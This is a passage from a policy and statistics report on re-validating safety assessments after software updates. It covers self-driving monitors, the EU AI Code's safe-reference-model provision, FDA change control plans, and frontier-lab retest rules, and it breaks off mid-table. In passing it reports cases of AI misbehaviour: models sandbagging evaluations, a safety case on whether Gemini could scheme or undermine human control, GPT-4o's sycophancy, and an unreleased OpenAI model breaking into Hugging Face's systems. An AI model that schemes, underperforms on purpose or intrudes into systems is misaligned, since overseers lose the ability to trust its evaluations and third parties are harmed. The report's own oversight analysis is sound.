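This figure can't exceed 0.80/0.90, or 89 per cent, however far the old version drives, because the remaining doubt is about the update and the old version's miles provide no information about that. To go higher, the developer needs to compare the two versions directly or drive the new one.

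Comparing the driving software alone may not be enough. Almost all manufacturers add a safety monitor, which watches for danger and can brake. Bishop and colleagues warn that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the particular vehicle. Suppose the old software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and the monitor stops 99 of them. The new software makes only 50, but they are of less familiar kinds and the monitor stops 45, so five get past it instead of one.

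### Confidence over several updates

Suppose an assessor who has seen all the evidence is 95 per cent confident that the old version meets the safety limit and 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version also meets the limit. The chance that at least one is false is no more than 5 + 10 = 15 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the new version meets the limit.

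If each new version is compared only with the one before, each further update adds another judgement that could be wrong, and the guaranteed confidence falls by 10 percentage points. If the judgements are independent, confidence is 0.95 × 0.9 after the first update, 0.95 × 0.9² after the second, and so on.

| Updates | Guaranteed, if each judgement is 90% certain | If those judgements are independent | Guaranteed, if each judgement is 99% certain |
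|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| 2 | 75% | 77% | 93% |
| 5 | 45% | 56% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 85% |

The car may be as safe as ever after five updates, but the developer has less reason to believe that it is. The retailer's assistant, by contrast, lost a point of quality with each change. The guaranteed figure does not predict how safe a new version will be, because that version can be slightly worse than its predecessor and still meet the limit.

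The developer can avoid much of this loss by comparing the fifth update directly with the original version. The developer then needs only one judgement at 90 per cent instead of five, and the guaranteed figure is 85 per cent again. But the fifth update probably differs far more from the original than from the fourth update, so that judgement may be harder to defend. Safe miles on the newer versions can also rebuild confidence.

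### When a long run of clean tests lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that the results of different miles or tests are independent, but failures often come in clusters. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions may cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor suspects that test results are correlated.

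In their model, x is the overall chance that a test fails and λ is the chance that another failure follows a failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster. The probability of n clean tests is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ is 1, this reduces to 1 − x for any n. Either every test fails or none does, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one. Something similar can happen if all the test cases are too easy, or if the software that checks the results doesn't recognise failures.

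In one of the paper's examples, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. The table also assumes that the assessor sees a 5 per cent chance, an invented figure, that the tests are positively linked. It gives the lowest confidence in the one-in-10,000 claim that is consistent with these beliefs.

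| Clean tests | Confidence that the system meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 40,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | Less than 0.1% |

At first, the clean tests are mostly evidence against an unsafe system with independent failures. After about 40,000, a longer clean run makes it seem more likely that something is wrong with the tests. In the least favourable case, a safe system fails exactly once in 100,000 demands, so it has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300,000 tests in a row, whereas an unsafe system whose tests are perfectly linked almost always passes them all.

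Confidence doesn't collapse if the assessor can defend some chance that the system has no faults, because a faultless system would also pass every test. If that chance is 70 per cent, as in the paper's nuclear example, and with the same 5 per cent suspicion, confidence levels off at about 93 per cent. A few failures can also help, because a failure followed by a pass shows that the tests aren't perfectly linked. Confidence can then eventually approach 100 per cent, although each failure means much more testing is needed.

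Even a slight suspicion that test results are linked can matter. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than about one demand in 21,000. If they have a suspicion of just 0.35 per cent that the tests are positively linked, they can be 99 per cent confident only that it fails on fewer than one in ten. More tests of the same kind won't solve this. The developer needs evidence about the tests themselves, which it could get, for instance, by planting known failures to see whether the checking software finds them.

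### What the driving log has to record

The usefulness of safe miles also depends on what the logs record. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's next planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish between the two.

The paper finds that a log giving only the total number of failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to be cautious. Its formulas suggest why. Suppose the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A monitor that is reliable overall but fails almost entirely in one way would be unlikely to produce two failures of each kind. With a detailed log, a cautious assessor has to allow for the possibility that a reliable monitor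 would be this lopsided, which makes the record weaker evidence of reliability. If the log gives only the total of four failures, that possibility no longer affects the calculation, so the assessor's confidence is higher.

Salako and Muhammad would ideally have the log include, for every decision:

- the version and configuration of the monitor
- the sensor and vehicle data it received
- the driving conditions, such as daylight, weather and type of road.

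Recording the software version matters most after an update, because the developer can't separate the new version's record from the old one's if the log gives only total mileage. Driving conditions matter too, because safe miles in summer are weak evidence of safety in winter.

Someone also has to judge whether each of the monitor's decisions was right. The log will usually show whether a move the monitor allowed led to danger. But if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To find out which, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. The paper doesn't account for errors in these simulations, so its results could still be too optimistic.

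### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The least favourable priors can look absurd because they put all the probability on two or three exact failure rates, which no engineer believes. Good evidence can also fail to change the result. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that if an assessor starts with an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, their method will still predict a failure rate no better than that after a billion demands without a failure. They call such a prediction neither useful nor credible.

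A small chance that a safety analysis is wrong can also account for most of the estimated risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), an engineer is 90 per cent sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is one in 10 million, but it could be one in 100 if the safety analysis is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong.

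Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reply that these priors are the most cautious interpretation of the few beliefs the assessor has stated, not a representation of what the assessor believes. As the assessor adds detail, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Someone who finds the result too pessimistic can therefore improve it by stating and defending another belief.

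Strigini suggests looking for backup claims that would hold even if the main one failed. If the engineer can show that the chance of a mishap would be at most one in 10,000 even if the main analysis were wrong, the overall chance falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Safety analyses often contain the material for such claims, but nobody uses it because the main claim seems to make it unnecessary. Bishop and colleagues likewise expect further simulation and verification to tighten the initial limit while the cars are on the road.

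This is a good answer to an assessor who has more evidence than the calculation uses. If the assessor has no other evidence, the pessimistic result fairly describes how little they can prove, though it is still a poor estimate of how safe the car is. Waiting for more proof also does harm if the new software would prevent crashes.

A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the assessor's stated confidence is accurate. If engineers are 90 per cent sure that each update does no harm but are right only 70 per cent of the time, the "guaranteed" figures are too high. A developer could check this by recording the engineers' confidence before each update and later counting how many updates made the car worse. For rare events such as fatal crashes, the developer would have to use more frequent events, such as near misses, and show that they are a good guide to fatal crashes.

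## European and American rules that let an update rely on an earlier assessment

Regulators, like developers of self-driving cars, have to decide how much to rely on an old assessment after an update. Repeating the full assessment for every update would duplicate a lot of work and delay good updates.

The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each let some updates rely on an earlier assessment. The EU rule lets developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models compare a new model with an older one that counts as safe. The American rule covers medical devices. When the FDA authorises a device, it can also approve a set of future changes and the tests they must pass.

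### The EU's "safe reference model"

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means they are among the most capable and could do serious harm on a large scale. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

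The rule on earlier assessments is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Normally, a developer must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they aren't. It must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then describes this work in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

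Appendix 2 of the chapter relaxes some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference is the trusted baseline and the new model is the candidate. A model can serve as a reference if it meets three conditions:

1. Either it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
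2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has the weights and everything else it would need to do the full assessment itself.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The status applies to one risk at a time, so a candidate could qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for that of cyberattacks. Comparisons are between individual model versions, so a developer can apparently use the provision for an update as well as for a new model.

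The first condition allows companies to use older models as references even if nobody has assessed them under the Code. For example, GPT-4o was on the market before July 2025, so OpenAI could use it as a reference if the other two conditions hold. The drafters presumably gave some weight to these models having been in public use without a disaster. But as with fatal crashes, a short record without a rare event is weak evidence that the event is unlikely.

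### What the comparison has to show

To count as similarly safe or safer for a given risk, the candidate has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks again, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the candidate could cause this kind of harm.
2. On relevant, lightweight but state-of-the-art benchmarks, all the candidate's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
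3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A more capable flagship model will usually not meet the second condition, so the provision suits smaller and cheaper models, or updates that leave dangerous abilities about the same.

Under the second condition, an AI developer's candidate fails if it scores too high, whereas the retailer's fails if it scores too low. Careless testing, which would make the retailer's candidate look worse, therefore makes the AI developer's look safer. Suppose the reference scores 62 per cent on a test of hacking skills. The candidate scores 61 per cent with a prompt written for the reference and 70 per cent with a prompt adapted to the candidate. Only the first result would let it qualify. The Code tries to prevent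 this by requiring developers to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluations and to guard against models that deliberately underperform.

The Code doesn't set a number for the "negligible" margin. Some margin is necessary because an equally capable model will score slightly higher on some benchmarks by chance. With ten independent benchmarks and no margin, such a model would have about a one in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of them.

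However, a generous margin can hide a real increase in ability. Suppose the two models get the same score on 200 questions, and answers change as often as in the earlier 500-question example. Using a one-sided 95 per cent bound, the candidate's true score could be up to about 4.7 points higher. With 2,000 questions, that falls to about 1.5 points. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, so on a cautious interpretation the developer has to show that even an increase as large as the upper bound would be harmless. This resembles a non-inferiority test, except that it limits gains rather than losses.

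The third condition depends on what the developer knows, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Sycophancy may not be a systemic risk as the Code defines it, but a developer could miss weaker refusals in the same way. The testers' feeling that the model was slightly off might have counted as "other reasonable grounds" for concern, but the Code doesn't specify how strong such grounds must be.

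### The duties that fall away

| Duty | Normal rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outsiders during the full assessment | Required for each systemic risk, unless the developer can't find qualified evaluators | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
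| Model Report updates every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Required if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The developer still has to identify the risks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a Model Report that explains how both the reference and the candidate meet the conditions. The Code doesn't expressly excuse the developer from doing its own evaluations, but it lets the developer avoid repeating earlier work that is still appropriate.

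The rule on six-monthly updates is part of a wider timetable, in which most deadlines depend on events:

| Event | What the developer has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate change materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | Complete a new full assessment and update the report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Something else undermines that case, such as a serious incident, a new use or a better testing method | The same | Within a reasonable time after learning of it |
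| Six months pass since the last report on one of its most capable models | Send an updated report | At the six-month mark, with some exceptions |
| The developer approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |

The six-monthly rule exempts models that qualify as similarly safe, models that haven't changed since the last report, and models whose developer will release a more capable one in less than a month. The AI Office can accept an interim report and allow up to 15 more business days for the full one if it believes the developer is acting in good faith.

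Each Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would stop holding, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. The developer thus writes some of its own re-validation triggers in advance, when it has less reason to explain them away. These triggers work only if somebody notices the event. For a silent fault, such as the compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025, the time limit for updating the report would not start until the developer became aware of the fault.

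### When the reference fails, and whether references can form a chain

A reference model can lose its status after other models depend on it, for example if researchers discover that it gives far more help with biological weapons than its developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or meet all the duties it had avoided for the dependent models.

Six months is more than a third of the median lifetime of the commercial models in Ku and Siddiqui's list of retirements, but other duties may require faster action. A serious incident involving the reference model can be grounds for updating the dependent model's report, because the Code counts the reference as a "similar model". The developer may also keep a model in use only while it considers the risks acceptable. So the six months are best understood as time to complete the paperwork and the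 missing evaluations, not as permission to keep selling a model that now looks dangerous.

The grace period doesn't apply if the candidate itself changes. If a developer gives it new tools that make it materially more capable, the new assessment has to come first.

Suppose model A completes the full assessment, and model B qualifies as similarly safe by comparison with A. The Code has no explicit rule on whether B can serve as the reference for model C. The wording suggests that it can't, at least for models released after July 2025. A reference must have completed the "full" assessment, while the rule on failed references refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for models like B. If B skipped parts, it is hard to argue that it completed the full assessment.

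A developer could reply that B met all the Code's requirements and so completed the process. That reading is possible but fits the provision's purpose less well. Samwald and colleagues write in a recital that the chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. If B could be a reference, many minor increases in ability could add up to a large one, as the small losses did in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

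Under the stricter reading, C can still qualify, but the developer has to compare it with A or another fully assessed model. This limits the total increase, but the comparison is harder to defend if C's design differs greatly from A's.

### Losing the independent check

Under the Code's exemption from external evaluation, the developer chooses the reference, identifies the risks, picks the benchmarks and judges whether any difference matters. Nobody outside the company has to confirm the result before release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, summarises the exemption as applying to a model "already proven comparably safe", but the Code requires less than proof.

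There is a good case for the exemption. The Code is based on proportionality, the principle that scrutiny should match risk. If outsiders have already examined a large model, they will probably learn little from examining a weaker version of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that qualified evaluators are scarce, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that giving outsiders more access can strain a developer's staff. Evaluating a weaker model therefore takes time away from evaluating the next flagship.

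Invented numbers can illustrate how much work this might take. Suppose developers claim the status for 100 models, five of which are actually riskier than their references. The developers' own comparisons catch four of the five and accept the fifth, along with the 95 sound models. If an external evaluation catches a riskier model 60 per cent of the time, evaluators would have to examine about 160 accepted models to find one that the developer had missed. At 20 business days each, that would take one team nearly 13 years.

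That may be too expensive for a small model that writes emails, but it could be worthwhile for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, where one mistake could kill many people.

However, nobody knows the real figures. *Expanding External Access* argues that better access for outsiders reduces false negatives, where tests miss dangerous abilities. If models that qualify are never evaluated externally, nobody will learn how often developers are wrong about them. Developers also make correlated mistakes. If a company's tests understate its reference model's hacking skill, the same tests will probably understate the candidate's, and the comparison will look fine.

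The reference model may not have had an external evaluation either, because it was on the market before July 2025 or because its developer tried and failed to find qualified evaluators. The assessments of both models would then rest entirely on companies' own judgement.

The exemption also removes later opportunities to find a mistake. Outside evaluators lose their right to free access after release, and the public may not get a summary of the Model Report. That leaves the AI Office as the main check. It has been able to run its own evaluations since 2 August 2026, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that it has to enforce the rules using definitions that partly come from the developers. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing.

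External evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, so they may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and it forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules. These provisions help, but they may not remove that hesitation.

A sensible compromise would be for the AI Office to evaluate a random sample of the models that qualify. If it evaluated thirty and found no mistakes by developers, the 3/n rule would support a claim that developers are wrong less than about 10 per cent of the time. This would be much cheaper than evaluating every model, and developers would have a reason to be careful because their models might be selected. It would work only if the Office's tests were good enough to find the developers' mistakes.

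### Use of the EU provision so far

There seems to be no public example of a developer relying on the provision. But outsiders could easily miss a real case, because the developer sends its justification to the AI Office and the provision removes the duty to publish a summary. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in an example framework that developers can copy.

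The European Commission's work on the Code in 2026 has mostly concerned other parts. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The workshop's subject could eventually affect the provision, since a better supply of evaluators would weaken the argument for exempting models from external evaluation.

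In July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Under these clauses, which appear in some developers' frameworks, a company may go further with a model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The company also compares its model with another one, but that other model may itself be dangerous. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The EU's reference model is a better baseline because a developer can't use a model as its reference if there are reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

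### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new authorisation. This is awkward for AI software, which the manufacturer may want to retrain several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve the changes in advance, when it reviews the device.

The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024, as Ropes & Gray (2024) describe, and published the current version in August 2025. It had also proposed similar plans for devices without AI, according to King & Spalding. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

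- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their likely impact.

The second part, the modification protocol, contains the tests and the pass marks. The third part explains the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks. It should consider the changes together as well as separately, because changes can interact, as OpenAI suspected they did in its April 2025 update.

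In an invented example, a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs taken with one kind of camera. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on new photographs and to add support for a second camera. Before releasing either change, the company has to test the updated software on patients whose photographs it didn't use in training. It may release the update for a given camera only if the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, is at least 87 per cent. A real plan would also need a minimum specificity, so that the software couldn't pass by calling every patient ill.

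| Camera | Patients with the disease | Cases detected | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 364 (91%) | 88.6% | Pass |
| Second | 100 | 90 (90%) | 85.1% | Fail |

The company can release the retrained software for the original camera but not for the second. The second camera's score is probably good enough, but 100 patients are too few to show it. If the company tested 300 patients and the software still detected 90 per cent of the cases, the lower bound would be just above 87 per cent and the update would pass.

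Suppose the company then wants the software to detect glaucoma as well, or to read photographs that patients take at home with their phones. Neither change is in the plan, so the plan can't authorise it, however good the test results are. The company has to check whether it needs a new submission, and for a new disease it almost certainly does. The guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The company also can't use the plan for a listed change that fails its tests.

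US law is clearer than the EU Code about chains of comparisons. Many medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows comparison only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not with a version later changed under the plan. Pre-approved updates therefore can't gradually shift the standard for new devices.

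This doesn't prevent a single device from getting worse. In the invented plan, a later update could lose most of the earlier gains and still pass, unless the plan also required comparing it with every approved version, as Feng and colleagues propose.

The guidance's recommendations are good evidence of what the FDA wants to see before it authorises a plan, but they don't establish that updates made under plans perform as well in hospitals as they did in tests.

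### Who sets the pass mark, and when

| | EU provision | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptance criteria | The developer, within the Code's general conditions | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA reviews them |
| When | The Code sets no date before the comparison | During the FDA's review, before the manufacturer makes the changes |
| Baseline | A reference model that the developer chooses | The authorised device and the criteria in its plan |
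| What the update has to show | No material increase in a systemic risk | It meets the criteria for a listed change |
| What the regulator sees | A report on the model, normally by the time of release | The plan, but no new submission for each update that follows it |

The main advantage of the FDA's approach is that someone outside the company agrees to the pass mark before anyone knows the result. A manufacturer that misses an 87 per cent limit can't decide afterwards that 85 would have been enough. Under the EU provision, a developer could run its benchmarks, find that the candidate scores three points higher than the reference, and only then decide that three points is a minor increase, though it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

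Neither scheme guarantees that an outsider tests each update. The FDA checks the method in advance and then relies on the manufacturer to apply it honestly. This is reasonable when the changes are narrow and the right answers are known, as with photographs of patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. This is harder to justify for general-purpose models, because their developers often don't know in advance what a new round of training will change and so can't list every modification. There is also no set of confirmed answers for testing whether a model would help someone plan an attack.

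Like the FDA, the EU could still review a developer's criteria for an update before the update is finished. Under the Code, every signatory has to write a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it manages risk, and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it. Before testing an updated model, a developer could use this document to name its reference model, the benchmarks and the largest increase it would accept for each risk. The AI Office could then object to a weak benchmark or an overly generous margin before the model is ready for release.

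## How long a frontier safety assessment is taken to hold

A developer that tests a model and finds no dangerous abilities still has to decide how long that result counts and which later models it covers. Google DeepMind tests its most capable models against "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One level concerns help with cyberattacks, and another concerns help with biological and other weapons. For each level, the company sets a lower alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below this threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

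Google DeepMind used this rule in spring 2025. It tested the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in four areas, and the model reached only one alert threshold, for cyberattacks. When an updated version followed six weeks later, the company repeated some of the cyber tests and relied on the March results for everything else. The new version solved 22 of 48 cyber challenges, compared with 21 for the old one, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level.

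### The margin the rule needs

The rule assumes that abilities grow smoothly enough that a model well below the critical level won't be followed within one testing interval by a model above it. The card describes the alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, and the company also runs tests after exceptional jumps in ability. The rule as stated in the card gives no figure for the interval or the margin.

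Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test is scored from 0 to 100, the critical level is 80, new models gain three points a month and the developer tests every six months. Scores could rise by 18 points between tests. The test may also understate a model's ability by four points, because users later find better prompts or connect better tools. The margin then has to be at least 22 points, so the alert threshold can be no higher than 58.

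That would still leave no time to respond. A model just below 58 could have a successor at the critical level six months later, so the developer would get the alert only when it already needed the safeguards. If the safeguards take two months to prepare, the margin has to grow by another six points, which lowers the threshold to 52.

A wide margin causes more alerts about models that aren't yet dangerous. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) covers a model released about 11 months after the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company reports that this model also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to a passage copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. So by the company's own assessment, the first alert came long before the danger. The company could no longer assume that new models were below the critical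 level for cyberattacks, so it had to do extra testing.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. This may only be a change of wording, because the thresholds still have the same purpose. But if the margin is narrower, the tests have to be more frequent. The framework also lets the company change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious, but the company would be deciding after seeing the result, which the FDA's plans for medical devices are designed to prevent.

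### The external review of April 2026

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examine how long DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro should be trusted. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, DeepMind argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals.

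The reviewers recommend that anyone who reviews such a case obtain its period of validity and a justification for that period. They found the assumption in the model card insufficient because some of the abilities that would undermine the case also make a product more useful. For example, a model that understands the setting it is working in is a better assistant. The developer is therefore working to improve some of the abilities that the model must lack for the case to hold.

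They also want the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For example, a developer could name a test that the current model fails and withdraw the case as soon as any version passes it. This would give staff a reason to act before the next scheduled test.

Observations like these are useful only if the case defines what it covers. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If the company gave the model long-term memory or opened it to another department, nobody could be sure whether the old argument still applied.

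Each reviewer worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. If a safety case were valid for six months, a three-month review would take up half of that period. The paper appeared in April 2026, two months after the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers had only limited contact with the developer, so a review with better access might be faster. Even so, outside reviewers will probably struggle to keep up unless they can reuse much of their earlier work.

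### What makes developers test again

A developer can tie the next test to training compute, elapsed time, measured ability or a new release, and each has a weakness:

- Retesting after every fourfold increase in compute, for example, would be easy to audit but would miss gains from better tools and prompts.
- A fixed date is simple, but a large jump in ability can come the day after a test.
- Scores on general benchmarks respond to real gains, though not necessarily in the dangerous ability.
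- Testing before each release covers every product but can miss a model that staff are already using.

The next table compares the rules in Google DeepMind's current framework with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI is rewriting.

| Trigger | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Full assessment before the first external release, with possible exceptions for low-risk releases | Tests before external release |
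| Updated version | Full assessment if its abilities have grown and the company believes this could undermine the earlier safety justification | Tests if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain |
| Internal use | Risk assessments at various stages, before and after release | Tests for agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Training compute | No fixed multiple | No fixed multiple |
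| Elapsed time | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| Faster progress or better testing methods | May test more often or change alert thresholds | Reassesses its evaluations as needed |

Both companies rely mainly on releases and measured ability. OpenAI also retests a model if a new way of using it, such as customer fine-tuning or a release of the weights, makes the old report inapplicable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Anthropic's policy, which uses measured capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds determine what a developer has to do after a test, but the developer needs a separate rule for when the next test is due.

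In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. The 2026 version is more detailed. After each round of post-training (the training that follows a model's main training run), the company checks whether the updated model has gained enough ability to need a full assessment. It considers the model's origin, size, types of input and general benchmark scores, and may also run short versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

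This procedure could miss an update that makes a model much better at one dangerous task but hardly changes its general scores. The old assessment also remains valid unless the company believes that the gain could undermine it, so a company that is unsure will tend to keep the old result.

The 2026 revision also added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. One concerns a model's ability to undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google DeepMind will reassess the risk "periodically". This partly meets the reviewers' request, but the framework doesn't define the period.

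OpenAI's framework had its own expiry condition. In April 2025, the company expected to update it before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two thresholds. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress in August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

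A test scheduled just before public release would have been too late to prevent that break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The 2025 framework already allowed tests during development, but only if OpenAI's forecasts suggested that a model could pose a severe risk before release.

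### Testing a six-month interval

The EU Code generally requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models every six months. Whether such an interval is short enough depends on the pace of progress. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, then in six months it grows by a factor of

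2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. If the developer tests every six months, the alert threshold can be no higher than about 14 hours. If the developer also needs two months to prepare safeguards, the threshold has to allow for eight months of growth, or two doublings, and falls to 10 hours.

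The same calculation gives the longest safe interval for a given threshold:

interval = doublings between alert and critical level × doubling time − preparation time

The next table uses this formula with two months of preparation. It is an illustration and assumes perfectly smooth growth and accurate tests.

| Alert threshold, as a share of the critical level | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
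|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| One half | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| Two-thirds | No safe interval | 10 days | 2 months |

Six months can be safe even when progress is fast if the margin is wide, but it can be much too long if the margin is narrow. Outsiders can't properly judge a published interval unless the developer also publishes the margin.

However, a 2.8-fold increase in task length doesn't necessarily make a model 2.8 times as dangerous. An attack may depend on one step that the model can't do at all, such as difficult laboratory work. If the model improves only at the other steps, the danger may hardly change. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave detailed technical information about weapons, but Google DeepMind judged that it didn't consistently get users past the key bottlenecks.

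A model's danger can also grow much faster than its general ability. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. If the model's chance of success at each step rises from 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 3 to 35 per cent.

The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro are a small example of how the measures can differ. The second version scored five percentage points higher on a general programming benchmark but solved only one more of the 48 cyber challenges. This is weak evidence that its cyber skills stayed the same, because a test of 48 challenges could easily miss a substantial gain. The standard error of the difference is about ten percentage points if the two results are treated as independent samples.

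An average growth rate also doesn't show sudden jumps. If a developer releases a much stronger model once a year, its models may make no progress for 11 months and then a year's progress in one day. A six-month interval based on the average would be too long whenever a release fell between two tests. Both companies' rules address this by requiring tests before a new frontier model's external release, so internal use is the more serious gap.

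### A register of evidence with expiry dates

Some researchers propose giving each piece of evidence its own expiry date. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, describes a register in which every entry records:

- the claim and the test that supports it
- the exact configuration and conditions that the developer tested
- the date of the evidence and the person responsible for it
- a date by which someone has to review the evidence
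- if needed, a hard expiry date, after which the evidence no longer supports the claim
- the components on which the evidence depends, and how heavily.

When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and the strength of the dependence. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Very small change ("patch") | Minor change | Major change |
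|---|---|---|---|
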